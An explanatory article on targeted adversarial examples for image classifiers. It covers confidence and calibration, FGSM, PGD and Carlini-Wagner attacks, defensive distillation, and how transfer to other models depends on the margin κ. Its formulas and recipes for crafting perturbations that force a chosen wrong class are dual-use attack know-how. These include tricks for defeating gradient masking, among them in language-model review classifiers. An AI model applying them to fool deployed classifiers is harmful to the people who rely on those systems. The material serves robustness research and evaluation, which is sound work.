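# Confidence of targeted adversarial examples and their use as training data

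## What are targeted adversarial examples and classifier confidence?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "panda", "gibbon" or "washer" for photographs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, and that the classifier then gets wrong. It is targeted if the attacker chose in advance which wrong class the classifier should give, and untargeted if any wrong class would do. Classifiers usually also output a confidence, a number that looks like the probability that the answer is right but can be very high for wrong answers on adversarial examples.

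The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They used GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. GoogLeNet classified a photograph of a panda as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then shifted each colour value in the image up or down by 0.007, which is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to a human, but GoogLeNet now classified it as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It classified the added pattern on its own as "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

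### From logits to confidence

A network of this kind ends in one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each one and divides by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. The classifier predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and its confidence is that largest value. For example, if three classes have logits 5, 3 and 1, their exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits would not change them. For this reason researchers often work with the margin, which is the logit of one class minus the highest logit among the others. The leading class in the example has a margin of 2.

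Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how bad an answer is. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, which for an image $x$ and a class $y$ is $J(x,y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) write it in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. In the example above, the loss is 0.14 if the first class is the right one and 4.14 if the third is. Targeted attacks depend on the fact that the same formula gives a loss for any class, including a wrong one.

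### Why confidence need not equal the chance of being right

Softmax outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, but any list of logits whatever will produce numbers like that. Whether they match how often the classifier is right is a separate, empirical matter. A classifier for which they do match is calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, of which 80 should turn out correct. Formally, with $\hat{y}$ the predicted class and $\hat{p}$ its confidence, perfect calibration means

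$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The measure that most publications report, according to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), is the expected calibration error (ECE). To get it, one sorts the $n$ test predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighted by how many predictions each bin holds:

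$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 85%, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 65% and an accuracy of 70%. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%. This single figure doesn't show that the first group is overconfident and the second underconfident. The ECE is also a biased estimate that depends strongly on the number of bins, according to *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026). *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that opposite errors inside one bin can cancel out.

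With 15 bins, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.53% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a much older and smaller design, had 4.85%. They suggest, plausibly but without claiming proof, that once a large network classifies almost every training image correctly, training continues to lower the cross-entropy by making the network more confident. Their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number $T$ that they fitted on held-out data. This reduced the 16.53% to 1.26% without changing any predicted class. With logits 5, 3 and 1, for example, $T = 2$ lowers the top class's confidence from 86.7% to 66.5%. Two classifiers can therefore agree on every image and still differ widely in confidence, so it is risky to compare the raw confidence of adversarial examples across models.

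*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current-generation image models tend to be underconfident on data like their training data, whereas Guo and colleagues found overconfidence in earlier models. Neither result shows how a model behaves under attack, because calibration is an average over inputs from some distribution and an attacker searches for particular inputs. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on ordinary photographs and still label the altered panda image a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. For medical images, *CalCErt* (2026) aims to bound how much a small perturbation can change the calibration in each bin.

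### Targets, norms and budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples", and the problem they set themselves was a targeted one. Given an image $x$, a classifier $f$ and a chosen class $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces that class:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r) = l \ \text{ and } \ x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

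The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values in the legal range. An exact solution is hard to find, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for class $l$, and searched over the weight. One of their figures shows assorted images that the network AlexNet all classified as ostriches after changes that are hard to see.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) defines both targeted and untargeted attacks as finding the input $x'$ closest to $x$ whose predicted class lies in a set $\mathcal{T}$. This set contains only the target class $t$ in a targeted attack and every class except the true one in an untargeted attack, so any successful targeted example also counts as an untargeted one.

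"Closest" needs a measure of distance, and two are common. For a perturbation $\delta = x' - x$,

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The L2 norm of a change to an image is its Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The two can differ greatly. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 values, each between 0 and 1. Changing all of them by 0.01 gives an L2 norm of 1.73 and an L-infinity norm of 0.01. Switching three of them from 0 to 1 gives the same L2 norm but an L-infinity norm of 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither norm is a perfect measure of the difference people see.

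Many attacks fix a perturbation budget ε and try to mislead the classifier as much as possible while keeping $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$, rather than looking for the smallest change. The meaning of ε depends on the norm and the pixel scale. For example, ε = 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 equals about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### White-box and transfer attacks

How an attacker searches for an adversarial example depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, they have the whole network, including its weights, and can compute exactly how its output responds to each pixel. In a transfer attack, they make the adversarial example on one model and then try it on another whose internals they can't see. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes the usual method, in which the attacker sends inputs to the hidden model, trains a substitute to imitate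 the labels it returns, and attacks the substitute.

Adversarial examples made for one network can fool another because different networks share some of their mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. That network misclassified all of them, and a second network with fewer units misclassified 20.3%. Random noise of a larger average size caused no errors in the second network.

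### One step up, or one step down

White-box attacks mostly rely on the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss changes as that value rises. (Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. An attack leaves the weights alone and changes the image.) Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the cheapest possible use of it, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM): compute the gradient once, keep only its signs, and move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss of the true class. The targeted version moves every pixel in the direction that lowers the loss of the target class. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, set out the two formulas one after the other:

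| Attack | Formula | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted (FGSM) | $x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y_{\text{true}}))$ | up the loss of the true class |
| Targeted | $x' = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y_{\text{target}}))$ | down the loss of the target class |

Since the loss is $-\log p$, lowering the target's loss is the same as raising its probability. Naming in the literature is somewhat loose. For example, Carlini and Wagner call the targeted formula the fast gradient sign method.

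The panda example is an untargeted attack. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the image to increase the loss on its true label, and the classifier labeled it "gibbon" without that label having been chosen as a target. Retellings can obscure this. An OpenAI post that Goodfellow co-wrote describes the perturbation as calculated to make the image pass for a gibbon, which sounds like a targeted attack. The distinction matters for understanding how targeting affects confidence, because the classifier's 99.3% confidence in the wrong label came from an untargeted attack.

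FGSM also produced confident errors on many images besides the panda. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues got a maxout network (a standard design of the time) to misclassify 89.4% of FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, a similar network misclassified 87.15% with a budget of 0.1 and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Confidence also depends on the kind of model. A shallow RBF network, whose units respond only near particular points, misclassified 55.4% of such examples on MNIST, but its confidence in those errors was low.

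They explain that such small changes can have such large effects because the effects of changing each pixel add up. Suppose a logit is a linear function of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. Moving each pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the logit by $\varepsilon m n$. For fixed ε and $m$, this increase grows in proportion to $n$, so it is larger for larger images. For the image of 30,000 values, with ε = 0.01 and an average weight size of 0.01, the logit rises by 3. If the other logits don't change, the odds in favour of that class increase about twentyfold. Real networks are only roughly linear, so this is an idealisation.

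### Many small steps

Because a network is only roughly linear, the gradient at the original image becomes a poor guide further out. The obvious repair is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues, in the paper on the physical world, did this with both formulas:

$$x_{i+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\bigl\{x_i + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_i, y_{\text{true}}))\bigr\} \quad \text{(untargeted)}$$

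$$x_{i+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\bigl\{x_i - \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_i, y_{\text{target}}))\bigr\} \quad \text{(targeted)}$$

The search starts from $x_0 = x$, and $\alpha$ is the size of one step. Clipping keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and inside the legal range. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 per step on the scale from 0 to 255, and took ten steps for ε = 8. They targeted the least-likely class, the one to which the network gives the lowest probability on the clean image, because untargeted attacks on ImageNet can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Targeting the least-likely class instead produces errors like mistaking a dog for an airplane.

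This procedure is generally called projected gradient descent (PGD), and most researchers now use the name for the version in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017). They start from a random point inside the budget and, after each step, project the image back to the nearest allowed point. For the L-infinity norm, this projection is the clipping described above, and for the L2 norm, it shrinks any perturbation longer than ε back to length ε. To test whether the starting point matters, they restarted the untargeted attack 100,000 times on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different points, but the final losses for any one image were close together, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. PGD limits the size of the change but does not control the final confidence,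 while Carlini and Wagner's attack also lets the attacker set a minimum margin by which the target class must win.

Adversarial training uses the same attacks to produce training data. At every training step, developers generate new adversarial examples against the current model and train it to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues describe this as a min-max problem, in which the attack raises the loss as much as it can within the perturbation limit and training lowers it.

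## How does a perturbation raise the confidence of a chosen class?

A classifier's confidence depends only on its logits, so to increase confidence in a chosen class, an attacker's changes to the pixels must raise that class's logit relative to the others. How much each logit changes depends on the loss that the attacker differentiates.

### The two gradients

For a target class $t$, the logarithm of the softmax formula is

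$$\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Its derivatives with respect to the logits are

$$\frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial z_t} = 1 - p_t, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial z_k} = -p_k \quad (k \neq t).$$

A step that raises $\log p_t$ pushes the target logit up in proportion to $1 - p_t$ and every other logit down in proportion to its class's current probability. An untargeted attack raises the loss of the true class, $J = -\log p_y$, whose derivative is $-(1 - p_y)$ for the true logit and $+p_k$ for each of the others. It therefore pushes the true logit down and the others up in proportion to their probabilities, so the most probable wrong class gets the largest upward push.

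Suppose a classifier gives three classes the logits 4, 1 and 0. Class 1 is the true one and class 3 is the target.

| | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 | Class 3 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| Targeted gradient | −0.936 | −0.047 | 0.983 |
| Untargeted gradient | −0.064 | 0.047 | 0.017 |

The targeted gradient almost entirely raises the logit of class 3 and lowers that of class 1. The untargeted gradient favours class 2 over class 3 by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, because their logits differ by 1. It is also about 17 times shorter than the targeted gradient, because the classifier is already confident in the true class and a small change in the logits hardly affects the loss.

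The attacker can't set logits one by one, since each pixel affects all of them. By the chain rule, the gradients with respect to the image are

$$\nabla_x \log p_t = \sum_k p_k \nabla_x (z_t - z_k), \qquad \nabla_x J = \sum_k p_k \nabla_x (z_k - z_y).$$

The targeted attack raises the target class's score relative to every other class, with most weight on the class that currently scores highest. The untargeted attack lowers the true class's score relative to the others, mainly the highest-scoring one.

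These weights change as the attack proceeds. If a targeted attack brings the logits to 0, 1 and 4, its gradient shrinks to (−0.017, −0.047, 0.064), because there is little probability left to gain. If an untargeted attack brings them to 1, 4 and 0, its gradient grows to (−0.953, 0.936, 0.017), and nearly all of the upward push goes to class 2. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same pattern for any number of classes. An untargeted attack that continues after the model's first error can therefore also make the model very confident in a wrong class, but the attacker doesn't choose which wrong class it predicts.

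A loss that depends only on the true class lowers that class's probability without determining which other classes gain probability. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) uses the term "class drift" for this lack of control. An untargeted attacker can reduce the drift by using the margin between the true class and its nearest competitor as the loss.

A higher loss on the true class doesn't guarantee an error. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) gives two perturbed versions of one CIFAR-10 image. The classifier still predicted the true class when its probability was 30.25%, because the rest was spread over several classes, but made an error on the other version, where the true class had 34.74% and the loss was lower. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a more extreme example. With 1,000 classes, the classifier can be right when the true class has a probability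 barely above 0.1%, at a loss of about 6.9, and wrong when it has just under 50%, at a loss of about 0.7. An attacker who maximises the loss would prefer the image that the classifier gets right. Targeted attacks avoid this problem, since the classifier always predicts a target that has more than half of the probability.

### What sign-based steps keep

FGSM and PGD under the L-infinity norm use only the sign of each pixel's gradient, and they move every pixel by a full step. Multiplying a gradient by a positive constant doesn't change its signs, so the 17-fold difference in gradient length in the example has no effect on either attack.

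The relative weights of the classes still matter because they can determine the sign of the step. For example, brightening a certain pixel by one unit might raise the logit of class 2 by 1, lower that of class 3 by 2 and leave that of class 1 unchanged. For the untargeted attack, the weighted sum of these changes is 0.047 − 2 × 0.017, or about +0.01, so the attacker brightens the pixel. For the targeted attack, it is −0.047 − 2 × 0.983, or about −2.01, so the attacker darkens the pixel. Both attackers change the pixel by the same amount, although the untargeted attacker gains almost nothing from it.

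Sign-based steps also stay the same size as the target's confidence approaches 1, even though the gradient shrinks. An iterative attack still moves each pixel by a full step each time, until the perturbation reaches its budget or the steps run out. This can raise the target's confidence far above the level at which the model first predicts that class. It stops working if the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, since zero has no sign.

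### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack searches for the smallest change to an input that makes the target class's score exceed every other class's score by a fixed margin.

1. The attacker replaces the image $x'$ with a new variable $w$, setting $x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every pixel automatically lies between 0 and 1, and no clipping is necessary. Clipping can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, and it can leave a pixel stuck at the edge of the range.
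2. The attacker picks a target class $t$, a confidence parameter $\kappa \ge 0$ and a constant $c > 0$, and uses gradient descent to minimise

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x'), \qquad f(x') = \max\bigl(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\bigr).$$

3. The attacker repeats the descent for different values of $c$, using a binary search to find the smallest value that still succeeds.

The function $f$ is the target's margin with its sign reversed, cut off at $-\kappa$. While the margin is below $\kappa$, descending on $f$ pushes the target logit up and the highest rival down with equal strength. For the logits 4, 1 and 0 this gives (−1, 0, 1), close to the targeted gradient above. But the cross-entropy gradient fades as the target's probability approaches 1, while the gradient of $f$ keeps its full strength until the margin reaches $\kappa$ and then drops to zero. After that, descent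 only shrinks the perturbation.

The constant $c$ sets how much weight the attack gives to a large margin relative to a small change. If $c$ is too small, the image hardly changes, and if it is too large, the first steps follow whichever direction improves the margin fastest, so the attack ends with a larger change than it needed. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1 and always succeeded above 1, but the larger values produced larger changes. They also restarted the attack from several random points near the image, because gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum.

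"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) uses κ = 0 in most of its experiments, where κ is the margin by which the target class's logit must exceed every other logit. This gives the smallest changes to the image, but the target's lead is so slight that even rounding the pixels to the 256 levels of an image file can change the classification. The paper repairs such cases by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

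### Why they used logits

Carlini and Wagner chose this $f$ after trying seven objectives. The results below are for 1,000 MNIST instances with randomly chosen targets and the tanh variable. For each instance, they searched over $c$ in 20 rounds of 10,000 descent steps.

| Objective based on | Mean L2 change | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy of the target | 4.35 | 100% |
| Margin between probabilities | 3.22 | 44% |
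| Smoothed margin between probabilities | 3.47 | 44% |
| Target's shortfall from a probability of 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% |
| Rescaled logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| Margin between logits | 3.47 | 100% |
| Smoothed margin between logits | 3.53 | 100% |

The means cover only successful attacks, so the low figure for the margin between probabilities comes from the easier half of the cases. Among the objectives that never failed, the margin between logits required the smallest changes, and the cross-entropy required changes about 25% larger.

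Raw probabilities give poor results because of the shape of the softmax. The slope of $p_t$ with respect to the target logit is $p_t(1 - p_t)$, which is tiny when the target starts with almost no probability, so $c$ has to be huge to move the image at all. The slope then grows exponentially as that logit rises, and the same $c$ becomes far too large. The average $c$ was a million for the objective based on a shortfall from 0.5. Carlini and Wagner extend this explanation to the cross-entropy, but it fits less well there, because the slope of $\log p_t$ is $1 - p_t$, which is close to 1 on the clean image. The slope of a logit margin is constant, so one value of $c$ can work for the whole descent.

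### Why confidence rises suddenly

They also blended each of the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with its adversarial version in varying proportions and recorded the target class's logit. The logit changed almost linearly with the proportion, and the correlation was above 0.9.

A steady change in the logits produces an abrupt change in confidence. Dividing the softmax formula through by $e^{z_t}$ gives

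$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq t} e^{z_k - z_t}}.$$

If one rival is far ahead of the rest, this is approximately $1/(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the target's margin. This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. Suppose the margin rises evenly from −8 to 8:

| Share of the way to the adversarial image | Margin | Target's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −8 | 0.03% |
| 25% | −4 | 1.8% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
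| 75% | 4 | 98.2% |
| 100% | 8 | 99.97% |

The first and last quarters of the perturbation each add less than two percentage points to the target's confidence, while the middle half adds 96. These figures are idealised, because a correlation of 0.9 leaves room for some curvature and the margin depends on the rivals' logits as well as the target's. But the pattern explains why an attacker who watches only the probabilities may see no progress for a long time and then sudden success.

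In an extreme case from *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2018), an attack changed the most influential pixels in an image of the digit 1 step by step, with 8 as the target. Over the first eight steps, the logit of digit 1 fell from 788 to 94, but the network still gave digit 1 a probability of 1 and every other digit a probability of 0. After the ninth step, it classified the image as a 4, again with a probability of 1. After the tenth, it gave digit 8 a probability of 0.9933. The logit of digit 8 started at −507, fell to −617 by the fourth step and ended at −11. The attack succeeded because the other logits had fallen below −11.

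### From κ to a minimum confidence

The same formula turns a margin into a guarantee. If the target's logit exceeds every other logit by at least κ, each of the $K - 1$ terms in the sum is at most $e^{-\kappa}$, and so

$$p_t \ge \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)e^{-\kappa}}.$$

The bound is exact when all the rivals are tied. If the margin is exactly κ, the probability also can't exceed $1/(1 + e^{-\kappa})$, and it approaches this value when one rival's logit is far above the others'.

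| κ | Minimum, 10 classes | Minimum, 1,000 classes | Maximum at a margin of exactly κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.96 | 0.99995 |
| 20 | 0.99999998 | 0.999998 | 0.999999998 |

With ten classes, κ = 5 guarantees a confidence of about 0.94, and κ = 20 guarantees almost exactly 1. With 1,000 classes, κ = 5 guarantees little, because the other classes can together hold most of the probability even when each has a small share. In practice, the other classes rarely all have equal scores. For instance, Wei and colleagues measured a confidence of 0.9933, which is what a margin of 5 over a single other class gives.

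To guarantee a confidence of $q$, one can solve the bound for κ:

$$\kappa \ge \log\frac{(K-1)\,q}{1-q}.$$

A margin κ of about 6.8 guarantees a confidence of 0.99 with ten classes, and 11.5 does so with 1,000. Raising κ further hardly changes the reported confidence but still changes the example. An image with a margin of 40 is further inside the target's region than one with a margin of 20, though both confidences round to 1.00. Carlini and Wagner used values of κ up to 40 to make examples that also fool other models.

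Like confidence, κ is not comparable across models. Dividing all the logits by 2 halves every margin, so κ = 20 is much harder to reach on a network with small logits than on one with large ones.

### When high confidence hides the gradient

Defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed as a protection against adversarial examples, shows what happens when logits become very large. The developer first trains a network with a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature $T$, such as 100. This network then labels the training images with probabilities instead of single classes. The developer trains a second network of the same size on those labels, again at temperature $T$, and sets the temperature back to 1 when that network goes into use.

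During training, the second network has to produce logits about $T$ times larger than usual to make up for the division by $T$. Without the division, these logits give extreme confidence. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$.

In the three-class example, the logits would become 400, 100 and 0. The probability of class 2 would be $e^{-300}$, or about $10^{-130}$. Yu and colleagues put the limit below which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero at about $e^{-103}$. All three entries of the untargeted gradient would be zero, so the attacker would have no direction to follow. The targeted gradient of $\log p_t$ would still be (−1, 0, 1) in exact arithmetic, but a program that computes $p_t$ before taking its logarithm would first round $p_t$ to zero.

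Defensive distillation looked very strong in the original experiments on MNIST, where the success rate of an existing attack fell from 91% at temperature $T = 1$ to 24% at $T = 5$ and 0.5% at $T = 100$. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which works on the logits directly, succeeded on every image. Across networks they trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, they found practically no relation between temperature and the size of the change needed (a correlation of −0.05), and they concluded that distillation adds almost no protection. This slightly overstates the result for CIFAR-10, where distillation raised the mean L2 change for random targets from 0.33 to 0.60, although 0.60 is still small.

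Dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax was enough to make Szegedy and colleagues' attack work again. FGSM still failed after this correction, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why, so vanishing gradients may not be the only reason the attacks failed.

The same thing has happened since, sometimes by accident. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, studied language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They divided an ordinary model's logits by a very small temperature, which raised its average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98% without changing any of its answers. Its accuracy under an attack that swaps words for similar ones rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. But when they recalibrated a copy of the model with temperature scaling, made adversarial examples on that copy and tested them on the overconfident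 model, accuracy returned to 17.8%.

The same effect appeared in a published adversarial training method, which happened to produce very overconfident models. Accuracy under the word-swapping attack was 56.5% before recalibration and 18.4% after it, so the method had added almost no robustness. Some of the attacks tested don't use gradients and rely only on how the probabilities respond to each change in the input. Extreme confidence disrupts these attacks as well, because the probabilities barely move.

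For image classifiers, Yu and colleagues address the problem by rescaling the logits before calculating the cross-entropy. They divide the logits by the gap between the two highest ones and multiply them by a factor they recompute at each step. On one CIFAR-10 defence, a 100-step PGD attack left an accuracy of 79.1% with the ordinary cross-entropy and 40.1% with the rescaled logits. That defence was an outlier, and for most of the others the correction lowered the measured accuracy by no more than about three percentage points. Yu and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, although their theory also covers targeted ones.

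### How confidence changes with the budget

In *Targeted View-Invariant Adversarial Perturbations for 3D Object Recognition*, Green, Ergezer and Zeybey (2024) found that the target's confidence rose and then fell as the budget ε grew. If a larger budget lets the attacker move the logits further, confidence should instead follow an S-shaped curve and stay near 1. They used 1,210 images of 121 objects seen from different angles, a random target for each trial, and the classifier MobileNetV2, which distinguishes 1,000 classes. They compared their own method, which computes a single perturbation and adds it to all the images, with the iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues. The budgets appear to be on the scale from 0 to 255.

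| ε | Iterative method, images used in the attack | Shared perturbation, images used in the attack | Shared perturbation, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 15 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Single-step FGSM never raised the target class's average probability above 0.01. On new images, lowering the true class's probability took a smaller perturbation budget than raising a chosen class's. At ε = 3, an untargeted shared perturbation cut the true class's average probability from 0.51 to 0.002, while the targeted one raised the target class's only to 0.61.

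Green and colleagues don't explain why confidence fell at large budgets, but the search must have failed to find high-confidence examples that still existed. Every perturbation that fits within a budget of 5 also fits within a budget of 50, so the highest confidence an attacker could reach never falls as ε grows.

The most likely cause is the step size. In Green and colleagues' update formula, each step moves every pixel by the full ε. A pixel can then only jump between roughly −ε, 0 and +ε from its original value, and at ε = 50 the gradient at one of these positions is a poor predictor of the gradient at the next. Kurakin and colleagues avoided this by moving each pixel by only 1 per step, whatever the value of ε. It isn't certain that Green and colleagues used such large steps, because their pseudocode has a separate step size with no stated value. Clipping may have contributed too, since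 a pixel that is already almost white can't become 50 levels brighter.

Overshooting can occur even if the logits are perfectly linear. Suppose the true class, the target and a third class have logits 4, 0 and −3, and each unit of movement in some direction changes them by −2, +2 and +3. After two units the logits are 0, 4 and 3, and the target has a probability of 72%. After four they are −4, 8 and 9, and the target's probability has dropped to 27%. The third class has almost no effect on the gradient at the clean image, because the gradient weights it by its probability, which is only 0.0009 there. Recomputing the gradient after small steps would show the third class's growing influence before it overtakes the target.

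Wei and colleagues applied the same untargeted FGSM pattern to an image of the digit 1 at different strengths. The network still recognised the digit at 0.05, but classified it as a 7 at 0.1 and as an 8 at 0.2. An attacker who wanted a 7 would have succeeded at 0.1 but failed at 0.2.

In the same experiments, stronger untargeted attacks made the network less certain overall. Wei and colleagues measured the entropy of its predictions, which for ten classes ranges from 0 bits (all the probability on one class) to 3.32 bits (equal probability on every class). For images of the digit 1, the average entropy rose from 1.96 bits at a budget of 0.05 to 3.27 bits at 0.2. Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network, by contrast, was very confident in its errors on MNIST at a similar budget.

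Success rates are a poor measure of confidence, because an attack succeeds as soon as the margin is positive. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports that white-box attacks on convolutional networks for medical images succeeded between 93.1% and 94.1% of the time at every budget from 2/255 to 32/255. Confidence could have risen, stayed level or fallen over that range, so measuring how it depends on the budget requires recording the probabilities or, preferably, the logits.

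## Do more confident adversarial examples fool other models more often?

Adversarial examples made with a larger margin κ on the source model (the model the attacker uses to make them) usually transfer to other models more often, but they require a larger change to the image. Softmax confidence predicts transfer poorly, however, and some of the attacks that fool their source model most reliably transfer worst.

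### Raising κ

Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on MNIST, each on half of the training images. They made adversarial examples on one network with κ between 0 and 40 and tried them on the other. The share that transferred rose linearly from κ = 0 and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. When they replaced the second network with a defensively distilled one, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40.

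With κ = 0, an example lies barely inside the target class's region on the source network. The region's boundary is slightly different on another network, so the example may fall outside it there. Suppose the target's margin is lower on the second network by an amount spread evenly between 0 and 20 across images. Then κ = 5 is enough for a quarter of the images, κ = 10 for half and κ = 20 for all of them. Carlini and Wagner don't offer this explanation, but it would produce the straight line they found.

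The distilled network probably needed a higher κ because it was somewhat harder to fool in general. Direct attacks with random targets needed a mean L2 change of 2.2 on the distilled MNIST network, compared with 1.76 on the ordinary one. The distilled network's very large logits can't be the reason, because only the order of the logits decides the class.

Raising κ improves transfer only up to a point. In *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2018) made 9,000 examples on an ordinary MNIST network at each value of κ and tested them on a distilled one. At small κ, hardly any transferred. For random targets, the transfer rate peaked at nearly 98% at κ = 50 and then fell, because at higher κ the attack often failed to reach the required margin even on the source network.

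### What a larger κ costs

In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) measured how much distortion adversarial examples need to transfer to another network. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks with the Carlini-Wagner attack and tested the resulting examples on networks of the same design trained from different random weights. They counted any error by the second network as a transfer.

| Network | Trained with | κ | Mean L2 change | Transfer |
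|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | SGD | 0 | 0.178 | 3.9% |
| ResNet18 | SGD | 30 | 0.991 | 82.9% |
| ResNet18 | Adam | 0 | 0.141 | 3.1% |
| ResNet18 | Adam | 30 | 0.265 | 25.1% |
| VGG11 | SGD | 0 | 0.303 | 6.3% |
| VGG11 | SGD | 30 | 1.185 | 95.1% |
| VGG11 | Adam | 0 | 0.232 | 1.9% |
| VGG11 | Adam | 30 | 0.369 | 5.9% |

On the ResNet18 trained with SGD, raising κ from 0 to 30 multiplied the transfer rate by about 22 and the size of the change to the image by 5.6. On the one trained with Adam, the same increase in κ less than doubled the size of the change and produced much less transfer. This is probably because the Adam networks' logits respond more strongly to each pixel, so a smaller change is enough to reach a margin of 30.

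In this table, transfer rates track the size of the change more closely than κ. For VGG11, examples made with κ = 0 on the SGD-trained network and with κ = 30 on the Adam-trained network have similar L2 changes (0.303 and 0.369) and similar transfer rates (6.3% and 5.9%). The source network also affects transfer more than the target network does. With κ = 30, examples from an SGD-trained ResNet18 fooled Adam-trained ones 88.3% of the time, while examples from an Adam-trained ResNet18 fooled SGD-trained ones 14.9% of the time.

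The size of the change alone doesn't determine how often examples transfer, either. PGD changed the images for the SGD-trained VGG11 by more (an L2 change of 1.566) than the Carlini-Wagner attack did at κ = 30, but only 58.6% of the PGD examples transferred. The L∞ norm ranks the two attacks in the opposite order, because PGD could change each pixel value by at most 0.031, while the largest change in a Carlini-Wagner example averaged 0.129.

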